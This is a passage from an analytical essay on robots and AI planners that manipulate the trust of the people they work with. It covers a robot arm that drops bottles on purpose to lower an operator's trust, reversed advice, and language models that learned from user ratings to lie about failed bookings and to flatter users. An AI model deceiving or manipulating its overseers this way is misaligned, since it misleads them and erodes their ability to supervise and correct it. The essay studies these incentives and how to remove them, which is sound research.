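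Trickery doesn't explain nagging either, so some philosophers also count pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation. In one example, a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms with her, without being sure it is the best choice. Noggle's 2025 "Mistake Account" tries to unite trickery and pressure. On this account, a manipulator works by getting someone to make a mistake, which may be a faulty mental state or a choice against their own better judgement.

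Noggle also discusses two proposals that suit robots particularly well. Massimo Renzo says we manipulate someone when we interfere with their response to reasons so that they do the wrong thing, or do the right thing for the wrong reason. Michael Klenk thinks manipulators are careless, in that they use a method without regard to whether it shows the other person a reason to do what the manipulator wants.

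### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Most of these definitions assume a manipulator with motives. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) covers AI systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. It describes possible notions of manipulation that depend on incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An earlier version of the abstract proposed a single definition, but the final version does not.

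A system has an incentive for influence if it does better by changing what people do. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* gives the example of recommender systems, which may gain from making their users more predictable. A system can have intent without having a mind, as long as we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. A trust-aware planner meets this test almost by definition, since it calculates how each move will affect the operator's trust and later points.

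Susser and colleagues set a higher bar by requiring that the influencer intend the influence to be hidden. Chen and colleagues write that their arm's behaviours, including the deliberate failures, emerge from the model rather than being programmed by hand. But they gave the arm the option to fail on purpose. A designer who has seen the resulting policy in simulation and installs it anyway knows that operators will mistake the deliberate drops for accidents. That seems close enough to intending to hide that the drops are deliberate.

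Incentive and intent can't be sufficient for manipulation. A planner that displays an honest warning because it will lower the operator's trust has both, but influence that people know about and accept is persuasion. That leaves covertness and harm as the main factors that distinguish manipulation from other influence. A list of factors also leaves open how many of them an influence must have, and what makes all the combinations one phenomenon. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* calls theories built this way a "laundry list" approach.

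### Verdicts on the planners

The verdicts below are inferences from these definitions. The first row assumes the arm never fails, and the second assumes it usually drops the glass.

| Case | Hidden influence | Trickery or pressure | Incentive, intent, covertness, harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottles first, glass last | Doubtful: the operator sees the order but may not guess its purpose | No: the arm deserves the trust | Incentive and intent, some covertness, no harm |
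| Bottles dropped on purpose | Yes | Trickery: the operator thinks the arm can't lift bottles | Incentive, intent and covertness; harm is open to dispute |
| Reversed advice about protective gear | Yes | Trickery: the advice is insincere | Incentive, intent and covertness; harm if the operator follows the advice |
| One plate instead of two | Yes, if the person trusts the robot | Trickery: the person overestimates the robot's cost | All four |
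| A car that keeps drivers guessing | Doubtful: drivers notice the behaviour but may not guess its purpose | Pressure, and sometimes trickery | Incentive and intent, some covertness, harm through lost progress |
| More information on the display | No | No | Incentive and intent only |
| Less information on the display | Yes, if the operator doesn't know that something is missing | Trickery, if the aim is to hide faults | Covertness and harm depend on what is missing |
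| A truthful warning about the glass | No | No, unless it exaggerates or nags | Incentive and intent only |

Taking the bottles first looks most manipulative if manipulation is hidden influence. Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes manipulation as a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware" of it. Like the friends who post articles, the planner selects true evidence for the effect it will have, but this strategy doesn't depend on the operator being unaware of it. If a display announced that the arm would start with the bottles so that the operator could see how it performs, the successes would be just as good evidence.

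A designer could defend the bottles-first order by saying that the operator learns something true and relevant from it. This is a better defence than saying that the arm has to start with something. Defenders of nudges, which are subtle changes to how a choice is presented, make a similar argument about cafeterias, where some food has to be at eye level. Noggle finds this unconvincing. Passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse someone who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.

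The bottles may also mislead the operator. If the designers have overrated the arm, the planner still sends it to the bottles first, and the operator comes to believe that the glass is safe too. This belief is false but agrees with the planner's model. Writers who judge by the influencer's view would see an honest error, while those who judge by the facts might see manipulation. By Klenk's standard, the planner is careless even if the arm deserves the trust, because it counts only points and gives no weight to whether the arm's handling of bottles is evidence of how it will handle glasses.

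When the robot brings a single plate, the trusting person takes that choice at face value, whereas Losey and Sadigh's fully rational person works out that any robot with a carrying cost between 1/7 and 1 would bring one plate to influence them. If both people start with the same wide range of possible costs, the rational person still estimates the cost at 4/7 on average, not far below the trusting person's 2/3 and well above the true 0.2.

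If manipulation is hidden influence, the robot manipulates only the trusting person, because the rational person has already allowed for a bluff. If manipulation is trickery, the robot tries to manipulate both, since it wants both to overestimate its cost. Tricking someone who relies too much on an assistive robot and needs the exercise might not harm them, but it would still be trickery.

An unpredictable car can influence drivers without deceiving them. A driver may give way because the car might not, and may know that the car is unpredictable for this purpose. This is pressure, as with the doctor's patient, but it probably isn't manipulation under Noggle's Mistake Account, because giving way to a car that may hit you is sensible. One planner that Sagheb and colleagues tested went further and rewarded the car for making drivers doubt whether it was trying to avoid collisions at all. If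 the car does try to avoid them, the doubt is unwarranted and the car is tricking the driver.

Withholding information is harder to classify than adding it. Susser and colleagues see nothing manipulative in nutrition labels, which have an obvious purpose and help people make an informed choice. But Noggle points out that choosing which facts to present may be manipulative. In the armour study by Akash and colleagues, the thermal images tended to lower trust by exposing bad recommendations. Their planner was not rewarded for trust itself, but one that was could increase its reward by withholding the images, without showing anything false.

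A truthful warning can still be manipulative. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die. Likewise, a display could report that the arm "succeeds with one glass in ten" or "drops nine glasses in ten". If software picks the wording for its effect on trust and never reveals this, the operator gets a true statement with a hidden purpose. Susser and colleagues regard one such case as plausibly manipulative, in which Minnesota tried to get more residents to pay their taxes by telling them that 90% already did.

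### The defence of staged failure

Deliberate failure is harder to judge than the case of the single plate, because the operator may end up better off. If the arm usually drops the glass, the operator is right to move it by hand, but that decision rests on false evidence, since the arm failed at the bottles on purpose.

The first point in its favour is that Chen and colleagues assume the operator and the robot share one measure of performance, so the arm can't gain by making the operator worse off, as the plate-carrying robot does. The operator knows the points penalty for a broken glass and presumably wants to avoid it.

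Since the arm can't speak, a defender could also describe the dropped bottles as a crude warning, given in the only form available.

Staged failure can also increase the expected reward. In the earlier invented example, an operator whose trust is 5 leaves the glass to the arm 83% of the time, and one whose trust is 3 does so 14% of the time. Leaving the glass to an arm that drops it nine times in ten loses 7.8 points on average, so lowering trust from 5 to 3 saves 0.69 × 7.8 = 5.4 points, against the 0.9 points lost on three bottles at the reduced reward. The operator's mistakes also become less serious, because wrongly thinking that the arm can't lift a bottle loses at most 0.3 points per bottle, compared with 7.8 for wrongly leaving it the glass.

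Some definitions support this defence. According to Noggle, Anne Barnhill counts influence as manipulation only if it makes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal in ways that are typically against their interests, or probably are in the present case. Staged failures that reliably help the operator might not meet this definition. They would also arguably lack harm, one of the four factors that Carroll and colleagues list.

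### The objections to staged failure

You can share someone's goal without agreeing to their methods. In the example of the articles, you already agreed that you shouldn't drink, but Susser and colleagues still conclude that your friends manipulated you. Renzo's definition fits the staged failure almost exactly, because the operator does the right thing for the wrong reason. Noggle writes that few philosophers, if any, defend the claim that manipulation is wrong only when it harms the target.

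Consent also has practical value, because the operator may have information that the planner lacks. Perhaps the glass is already cracked and nobody wants it, or the operator has an injured wrist, which the points table doesn't account for, and would rather risk the glass than lift it. After an honest warning, the operator can weigh this against the risk. A staged failure misinforms them and pushes them towards the planner's answer.

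The false belief about the bottles may also do more harm later. An operator who has watched three bottles fall may stop the arm at the next can, which loses 2 points if the arm would have succeeded. On the following shift they may carry every bottle themselves. The true belief about the glass is also poorly supported, because it rests on drops that had nothing to do with glasses. If engineers later improve the arm's grip, an operator who knew about the problem with glasses can ask whether they have solved it, but one who has only seen bottles fall has no reason to ask.

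If the operator discovers the deliberate drops, that could do more damage than any of this. Suppose an operator thinks there is an even chance that the arm is bad with cans, where a bad arm drops 80% of them and a good arm drops 10%. After one drop, the probability that the arm is bad rises to 89%. Now suppose the operator learns that the arm deliberately drops half of the cans it would otherwise have lifted. A bad arm then drops 90% and a good arm 55%, so one drop raises the probability to only 62%. The operator has lost much of their ability to learn from real failures, which they need to supervise the arm at all.

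Asking operators for consent beforehand would not avoid this problem. They could agree that the arm will sometimes fail on purpose, much as employees know that some fire alarms are drills, but they would then treat every drop as possibly staged, so the drops would lower their trust less. Consent would still answer much of the moral objection. Noggle mentions misdirection in games and athletic contests as manipulation that may not be wrong at all, and an operator who had agreed to staged failures would be in a similar position to a player.

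Chen and colleagues cite a division of trust between people into ability, integrity and benevolence. They largely set the last two aside for their robot, arguing that automation has no intentions and that the robot and operator share a goal. This reasoning is weaker for an arm that drops a bottle because doing so will change the operator's mind, since that arm does have an intention by the test described above. An operator who found out could reasonably doubt the integrity of the arm or its designers, and watching the arm lift more bottles might not remove that doubt.

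Simulations can't show whether operators would forgive a well-meant staged failure. That would probably depend on the alternative they compared it with. Someone who accepts a staged failure as a way to keep a glass from breaking might reject it on learning that a warning light would have worked.

People who think manipulation is always wrong to some degree can still allow it when enough is at stake. Noggle's example is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. But on this view, the interrogator should still use an honest method if one would work. Chen and colleagues' robot arm could have used an honest method by reaching for the glass first, as it did before the researchers gave it the option to fail on purpose.

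## Which design gives a machine a reason to change trust

Chen and colleagues found the staged failures by working out what their finished planner would do. An engineer can often predict such behaviour from the system's structure. A machine has a reason to change an operator's trust if it scores some plan higher because of that plan's effect on trust. Trust-aware planners usually have such a reason. A fixed trust-following rule does not, but the system around it can acquire one.

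### Four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Trust affects whether the operator intervenes.
2. Interventions affect the planner's reward.
3. According to the planner's model, its own actions change trust.
4. The planner looks more than one step ahead.

Together, these premises mean that a move can earn points later through its effect on trust, so the planner has a reason to change trust whenever that gain exceeds the points the move loses. A reliable arm loses almost nothing by taking the bottles first, so even a small rise in trust justifies it. Dropping a bottle on purpose loses that bottle's points, so it has to change the operator's behaviour much more to be worthwhile. The premises don't concern honesty, so the same argument covers both moves.

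### Removing the premises

If a kitchen's safety rules require a person to carry every glass, trust has no effect on who moves the glasses, and the planner gains nothing there by changing it. The "myopic" planner that Chen and colleagues used for comparison also has no link between trust and who moves the glasses, so it would find no reason to build trust however far ahead it looked.

Interventions can also leave the average reward unchanged. An arm that succeeds with the glass exactly 75% of the time earns 0 points on average, the same as an intervention, so the planner gains nothing by raising or lowering the operator's trust. A designer could get the same result with any arm by giving the planner, after each intervention, the average score it would have earned by carrying on. An arm that drops the glass nine times in ten averages −7.8 points, so the planner's average score would be −7.8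 whether or not the operator saved the glass.

Both remedies fail if the designers reward trust directly. Yu and colleagues simulated a self-driving car that had to arrive with a trusting driver. The bonus that Guo and colleagues wrote by hand to discourage reversed advice also gives the machine a reason to raise trust.

A planner whose model treats trust as constant has no reason to change it, but this remedy depends on people writing the model. A system that learns from experience can pick up the effects of trust without a variable for it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about recommender systems, which choose posts or videos for users. To maximise clicks over time, such a system has to learn, at least implicitly, how its choices change its users.

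A planner that counts only the points from its current move has no reason to drive trust down, because it ignores any later benefit, but it can still take advantage of trust that is already low. In the search mission that Guo and colleagues simulated, the robot has nothing to gain from changing trust at the last site, yet it still gives reversed advice there to an operator whose trust is already low.

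Some influence brings an immediate reward. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes users doubt the recommendations later. A system that looks only one step ahead always chooses it, while one that looks further does not. They note that this problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A robot arm could do something similar if its display made an exaggerated claim just before the operator decided about the glass. Whether the claim and the decision count as one step or two depends on how the designers divide up the task.

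A longer planning horizon helps only if the model includes the later consequences. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues model an operator who discovers the deception, so their planners could optimize over a year without accounting for the effects of discovery.

### When dropping bottles pays

Take an arm that drops the glass 90% of the time and never drops a bottle by accident. Leaving the glass to it loses 7.8 points on average. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the operator intervenes at the glass after seeing the arm succeed with three bottles, and *q*₂ the chance after seeing it drop all three on purpose. The average scores are

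three successes: 3 − 7.8 × (1 − *q*₁)

three staged failures: 0 − 7.8 × (1 − *q*₂)

Staging the failures scores higher if 7.8 × (*q*₂ − *q*₁) is greater than 3, so the failures must raise the chance of an intervention by more than 3/7.8, or about 38 percentage points. If a bottle is worth only 0.3 points, the three failures lose 0.9 points, and a rise of more than about 12 percentage points is enough.

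If an arm's probability *p* of succeeding with the glass is below 0.75, the rise must exceed 3*b*/(9 − 12*p*), where *b* is the value of a bottle.

| Arm's success rate with the glass | Average loss if left to the arm | Rise needed, bottle worth 1 | Rise needed, bottle worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8 | 38 points | 12 points |
| 30% | 5.4 | 56 points | 17 points |
| 50% | 3.0 | 100 points | 30 points |
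| 70% | 0.6 | impossible | impossible |

When bottles have their full value, an arm that breaks half the glasses never gains by dropping all three bottles, because no change in behaviour can be worth more than 100 points.

The calculation leaves out discounting, but including it changes little. If later points count 1% less per step and the arm takes the can, the bottles and then the glass, the threshold rises from 38 points to 39. The calculation also assumes that the operator leaves every bottle to the arm. If the operator picks one up, the arm can neither earn that point nor fail on purpose with that bottle. Finally, the calculation leaves out the can. An operator who has seen three bottles fall may also stop the arm from taking the can, which loses 2 points if the arm would have succeeded. The policy that Chen and colleagues found avoids this loss by taking the can first.

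Staged failures look better than they are when compared with three honest successes. Successes raise trust, so they are the worst preparation for a glass that the arm will probably drop. A better honest plan is to reach for the glass first and then the bottles. Staged failures beat that plan only if they raise the chance of an intervention by more than 38 percentage points above its starting level. The next table uses the earlier invented formulas for trust and the operator's choice at the glass, and ignores random variation in trust.

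| Trust at the start | Intervenes at the glass if it comes first | Intervenes after three staged failures | Gain from staging, bottle worth 1 | Gain from staging, bottle worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 85% | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 44% | 93% | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 86% | 97% | −2.2 | −0.1 |

The planner has a reason to drop bottles only with the more trusting operators. This fits the simulated policy, where the arm stages failures only if the operator has let it take the can. In the model that Chen and colleagues fitted to real participants, interventions at the glass become much rarer only at the top of the trust scale, so for most operators the possible rise in interventions is probably smaller than in this table. That may be why Chen and colleagues reported staged failures for a bottle worth 0.3 points.

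### How a reason can return behind a fixed rule

A fixed trust-following rule does not compare plans. If the threshold for the glass is 4.5 and the trust estimate is 4, the machine leaves the glass to the operator, regardless of how that affects trust later.

The rule determines only who is in control. Other software controls which object the robot reaches for and how it moves, and engineers may train that software by trial and error. In the earlier comparison of the two designs, a robot governed by such a rule earned 5 points more by starting with the bottles than with the glass. Training that rewards the robot's points would therefore favour starting with the bottles, even though no part of the software models trust. The robot benefits from being trusted because the rule makes control depend on trust.

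Such training raises the estimate of trust, which may differ from the operator's actual trust. An estimator like OPTIMo lowers its estimate after an intervention, so training would favour anything that makes interventions rarer, including both good work and moving too fast for the operator to react. Li and Zhang's software can treat a burst of status requests as a fall in trust. A robot that sent constant reassuring reports might receive fewer requests, and so gain autonomy, without the operator trusting it any more.

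The direction of the influence depends on the reward. If breakages count in full, the software that controls a clumsy arm scores higher when the trust estimate stays below the threshold for the glass, so it could learn to drop bottles to keep the estimate low. If only successes count, an arm that saves one glass in ten still earns 0.3 points per attempt, so training favours getting access to the glass. All this is inferred from the structure of the system, since a limited search found no study of a learned robot policy behind a trust-following rule.

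Designers can also reintroduce a reason to change trust without any learning software. If a company tested two displays and kept the one that led to fewer overrides, it would probably remove the thermal images from the armour study by Akash and colleagues, since they tended to lower trust. The robot would still follow a fixed rule, but the company would have chosen the display for its effect on operators' later behaviour. Choosing the display by the team's score, in tests with robots of known and varied capability, would avoid this particular bias.

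### Operators who understate their trust

Operators may gain by misreporting their trust if control follows what they report. Suppose the software asks for trust as the probability that the arm will succeed with the glass, and the operator cares only about points. But if the threshold for giving the arm the glass is exactly 75%, the break-even point, an honest answer always gets the operator the outcome they prefer.

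Other thresholds reward dishonesty. If the designer sets the threshold at 50%, an operator who believes the arm succeeds 60% of the time expects to lose 1.8 points by saying so and nothing by claiming 40%. If the designer sets it at 90% to guard against overtrust, an operator who believes the arm succeeds 80% of the time expects to gain 0.6 points by claiming 95%. Operators may also misreport their trust for reasons outside the points table. Someone who fears being replaced by the robot might understate their trust at any threshold, and someone who is tired might overstate it.

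An operator who can always stop the arm has little need to understate their trust. If the override is weak, understating it may be the only way to regain control. In Li and Zhang's scheme, for example, an operator who wants a highly autonomous robot to obey has to lower the trust estimate, perhaps by sending extra status requests. This may protect the operator's authority, but it also makes the estimate an unreliable measure of trust. Estimates based on behaviour are harder to fake than ratings because an operator loses points by faking them, such as 2 points for stopping a reliable arm at the can to look distrustful.

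### Drawing the incentive as a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, provide a formal test for whether a system could have a reason to control something. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. One node is the system's decision, others are its rewards, and the rest stand for everything else that matters. For the trust-aware planner, part of the diagram is

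choice of move → operator's trust → intervention → points

A machine has a reason to change trust when it has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. The incentive exists if the reward would change if only the decision's effect on trust were different. For the operator in the table whose trust starts at 5, the clumsy arm averages −1.2 points at the glass after three staged failures. If the arm dropped the bottles but trust ended up where three successes would have taken it, the average would be −7.1. The reward from the best plan compared above depends on that plan's effect on trust, so the incentive exists.

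Their main result is that some choice of numbers for a diagram will create such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to a reward. Even when the path exists, the real numbers may not create the incentive.

A fixed trust-following rule is an ordinary node in the diagram, because nothing optimises it. It may change trust, but only as a side effect, and the definition excludes side effects. Once engineers train the robot's movements, the diagram gains a decision and a complete path:

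choice of move → operator's behaviour → trust estimate → autonomy → reward

Everitt and colleagues also show how a redesign can remove such a path. In their example, a recommender system earns a reward for clicks and may change users' opinions to get more clicks. Its designers could instead reward it for the clicks a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The predictions have to leave out the effect of earlier posts, so the designers could, for example, train that model on how each post would do if the system offered it alone. They could similarly score a robot arm using a model of the operator as they were at the start of the shift.

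The diagram shows whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. It is the same for an arm that succeeds with the glass 75% of the time, which would not do better by changing trust, and for one that succeeds 10% of the time. It also covers a single decision, so we must treat the planner's whole policy as one choice. Designers must know the causal links, and one missing arrow can hide an incentive. The method also does not address operators who misreport their trust. That is a problem for mechanism design, the study of rules for people with private information, which Everitt and colleagues distinguish from their own work.

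### Ignoring gains that come through trust

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this idea into a training method. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A path-specific objective rewards an action only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. To calculate this reward, the software replaces the delicate variable with the value it would have had under some default. The default can come from a trusted policy, a forecast of how the variable usually changes, or the variable's present value.

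In one example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the robot can push them into a river. An ordinary planner pushes the person and collects the 10 points. When the person's position is the delicate variable, the planner scores the short way as if the person were still there, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short way.

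For the table-clearing arm, the software would score every plan as if trust stayed at its current level. Three staged failures would then lower a plan's score with no benefit, so the planner would not choose them. It would still respond to unplanned changes in trust, such as after the arm accidentally dropped an object.

But the planner would also lose its honest methods. If trust never changes in the calculation, only the 1% discount decides the order. With a clumsy arm, that discount puts the glass last, because a later loss counts slightly less. The arm would succeed with three bottles first, which would raise the chance that the trusting operator lets it handle the glass from 83% to 91% and lose about 0.6 points. A planner that accounted for its effect on trust could avoid this by reaching for the glass first.

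Reversed advice would also continue if trust were fixed in the calculation. The robot would treat every site in the search mission like the final one and reverse its advice whenever the operator's trust was below a half. The bad advice would then lower trust further as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit, noting that their method makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm.

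They saw the same problem in a simulated recommender system whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

The method also needs a causal model. In tasks with several steps, experiments alone cannot measure the effects it depends on, although a simulation can estimate them under further assumptions. The delicate variable must be at least partly observable, which is a problem for a latent state like trust. Deciding what counts as delicate is also a moral choice. In the recommender simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' preferences but let the system build users' loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. Trust that a robot earns through good work looks more like loyalty than like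 a preference, but treating all trust as delicate would rule out earning it on purpose.

### Preferences that a system can influence

In the table-clearing task, breaking a glass loses 9 points whatever the operator thinks of the arm, so we can judge whether a change in trust helped. Carroll and colleagues study the harder case, in which the system's influence changes the standard by which people judge it. In their example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first exposure counts as −100 because Bob doesn't want it, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later exposure at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans for more than two steps. As with the dropped bottles, influence raises the total score if the later gain exceeds the initial loss.

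The paper defines influence by comparing how a person's preferences develop with the system and how they would develop if it did nothing. It then examines eight possible objectives for the system, all of which either allow undesirable influence or make the system so cautious that it often does nothing. One objective, which resembles the path-specific approach, judges actions by the preferences the person would have had without the system, but it can still go wrong. For example, a man whose great ambition is to become a poet might get constant encouragement to write, succeed, and find that he hates the life.

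Robots would have the same problem if operators' ratings became the reward. A planner rewarded for satisfying operators could raise its score by making them easier to satisfy, and the points table would no longer be an independent check.

### Models trained on user feedback

Experiments with language models come closest to showing what happens when a system learns from the people it can influence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the test settings, but within a few rounds it learned harmful ways to get better ratings. When a booking tool failed without the user's knowledge, the model claimed the booking had succeeded or tried to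 talk the user out of the trip.

Some of these behaviours need no foresight. In one setting, users described a personal problem and the model replied once. It learned to endorse whatever the user already wanted to do, much as the search robot takes advantage of low trust at the last site. In another setting, users asked whether to do something harmful, and those who did it tended to have a good experience and rate later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, influencing users' choices in a way that raised its later ratings. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic.

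When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the model also learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their background and treated the others properly. Mixing in more safety training improved the model's results on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Filtering the training data with a second model worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The experiments used simulated users and a model from 2024, so they show what this kind of training can produce, not how often deployed systems behave this way. A robot trained behind a trust-following rule might likewise look fine in tests with typical operators.

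In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million user conversations with Claude, an assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, where several of them work. They looked for conversations that might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to do so. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average.

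Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, the software that predicts which replies people will like and supplies the reward in training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply. These results suggest that undesirable influence can earn a higher reward from real people. The data are observational and don't show that training on feedback caused the behaviour.

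Other work concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a causal account of how training on human preferences can strengthen it. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarises the mechanism. If replies that agree with the user already tend to score well, the reward model learns to treat agreement as a sign of quality, and training then amplifies it. This can happen without the model planning or forming a picture of the user.

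Some developers now train models on engagement, such as likes and shares. *RLNVR* (2025) warns that a model trained only on engagement may learn to write clickbait, and it adds quality criteria and human review as safeguards. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a language model that predicts how a user will react to a new item, using data from the logs of 2.5 million users. This gives a recommender system something like the operator model in a trust-aware planner, though it is not evidence of manipulation. Whether the system has a reason to change its users depends largely on how many of their future reactions count in its training.

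## Ways to manage trust without misleading the operator

If an operator trusts a clumsy robot arm with the wine glass, a designer who rules out staged failures needs another way to correct that trust. Path-specific objectives don't help, because a planner that ignores its effect on trust has no reason to warn the operator either. Most of the honest methods researchers have tested change what information the machine gives people and when.

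### Warnings when people rely too much

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, point out that overtrust is hard to escape. People correct their trust when they see new evidence, but they may see none until they change how they use the machine. Okamura and Yamada propose a brief signal, a "trust calibration cue", that appears only when software detects overtrust.

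The software goes by what the operator does:

give a cue if the operator relies on the machine and *P*(operator succeeds) > *P*(machine succeeds)

An operator who relies on the machine presumably expects it to do better than they would. The software treats this choice as overtrust only if the machine won't do better, so overestimating the machine isn't enough. For example, an operator might believe a drone is right 90% of the time when it is right 80% of the time. If the operator would be right only 70% of the time, they get no cue, because relying on the drone is still the better choice.

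Okamura and Yamada tested the rule online with a simulated drone that looked for potholes at 30 points along a road. At each point, participants could let the drone inspect the road or examine the picture themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather, and an on-screen gauge always showed its current reliability. The researchers designed the pictures so that people would judge more than 75% of them correctly, which made taking over the better choice in bad weather. The cue appeared when a participant relied on the drone in bad weather and had already done so at least once at the previous two points. Depending on the group, the cue was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a drone with cartoon eyes or a written warning that the choice might not be a good idea.

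The results cover 116 of the 194 people who joined. Participants who got no cues kept relying on the drone in bad weather despite the gauge, whereas cues significantly changed people's choices. The evidence that people also inspected the road better is weaker. Okamura and Yamada report that one of the four cue groups was significantly better than the group without cues at telling damaged road from undamaged road.

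A cue like this doesn't mislead anyone as long as both success rates are right, and the researchers controlled those rates in the experiment. In a real inspection, an error in either rate could make the software warn people against a good choice. Someone who lets the drone inspect the road because they are short of time would also get a cue, even though their trust may be appropriate.

Displaying more information all the time can increase people's workload because they have to monitor it, according to *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*. The paper describes Pred-RC, a method that predicts how likely a person is to rely on the machine with and without a display of its confidence, and uses the prediction to decide whether to show the display. This is honest if the aim is to help the person make a better choice. But a company that only wanted more reliance could use the same prediction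 to hide low confidence from people who would be put off by it.

### Arguments for and against the machine's advice

A machine can also give people reasons to reconsider. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested this with a simulated assistant. Participants worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw the assistant's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. They then rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Laypeople with degrees answered science questions (30 people per condition), and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms (20 per condition).

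Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason had the assistant adapt to the user's last trust rating. It gave an explanation supporting its answer when trust was low, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Those are the best results across the settings they tried, so designers can expect smaller effects on average. A forced pause at moments of high trust also reduced overreliance, but pauses did not help people who trusted the assistant too little. The findings held when a real language model replaced the simulated assistant.

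Every argument in such a scheme can be true, yet the assistant selects it for its effect, and a counter-argument appears whether or not the advice is right. The assistant in the main science task was right 71% of the time. Since each question had two options, rejecting wrong advice meant choosing the right answer, and rejecting right advice meant choosing the wrong one. Suppose counter-arguments reduce the acceptance of wrong advice by *a* percentage points and of right advice by *b*. If the assistant shows them with all its advice, accuracy improves only if

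0.29*a* > 0.71*b*

So to improve accuracy, counter-arguments have to be about two and a half times as effective against wrong advice as against right advice. The gain in accuracy suggests that they often were, presumably because people can tell a good objection from a weak one. If the assistant were right 95% of the time, they would have to be 19 times as effective against wrong advice. A designer could also avoid presenting only one side by labelling the text as the best case against the advice and letting people open the arguments for it.

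The scheme requires a measure of people's trust, which participants in the experiment reported after every problem. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's interactions with the assistant, neither simple rules nor trained models could accurately predict when it was high or low. A robot that has to infer trust from the operator's interventions may well present its arguments at the wrong moments.

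### Apologies, explanations and denials

Social robots, which talk and gesture to people, offer further methods. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, Jelínek and Fischer (2023) tried to build, dampen, break and repair trust in a single session. A small humanoid robot described or mimed words for a participant to guess, and a wrong guess could lose the participant a chocolate. The robot first explained the rules and showed that it was competent, then referred to things in the room to create a shared situation. Next, it explained its limitations and how it processed information, which the researchers expected to dampen trust. It was then mean to the participant and played against them, and finally it apologised and behaved well again.

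Trust ratings were significantly lower after the unpleasant stage than at the start (*p* = 0.005), and the apology stage raised them again (*p* = 0.01). The drop was in moral trust, such as trust that the robot is honest and kind. Trust in the robot's performance did not change significantly (*p* = 0.07).

The study offers little evidence on honest dampening, because Jelínek and Fischer give no separate result for the stage in which the robot disclosed its limits. They name transparency as a priority for later work. They also excluded 10 of the 24 participants because of technical problems. The other 14 all went through the stages in the same order, so the passage of time could explain part of each stage's apparent effect. A hidden person operated the robot throughout.

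In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) measured how much trust an apology can restore, using a scale from 0 to 100. Thirty participants worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks for them and counted how many were left in storage. After a planned failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

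| Task | After a success | After a failure | After the apology | Share of lost trust recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

Naderi and colleagues found that a robot's apology after a failure mainly restored ratings of how friendly and communicative it was, while ratings of its competence recovered only in part. The apology did not make the robot any better at fetching or counting bricks. Participants seem to have distinguished friendliness from competence to some extent, but an overall trust score, or a trust estimate that moves with it, would rise without any new evidence about capability. The study had no group that saw the failure without the apology, so some of the recovery may have come from time alone.

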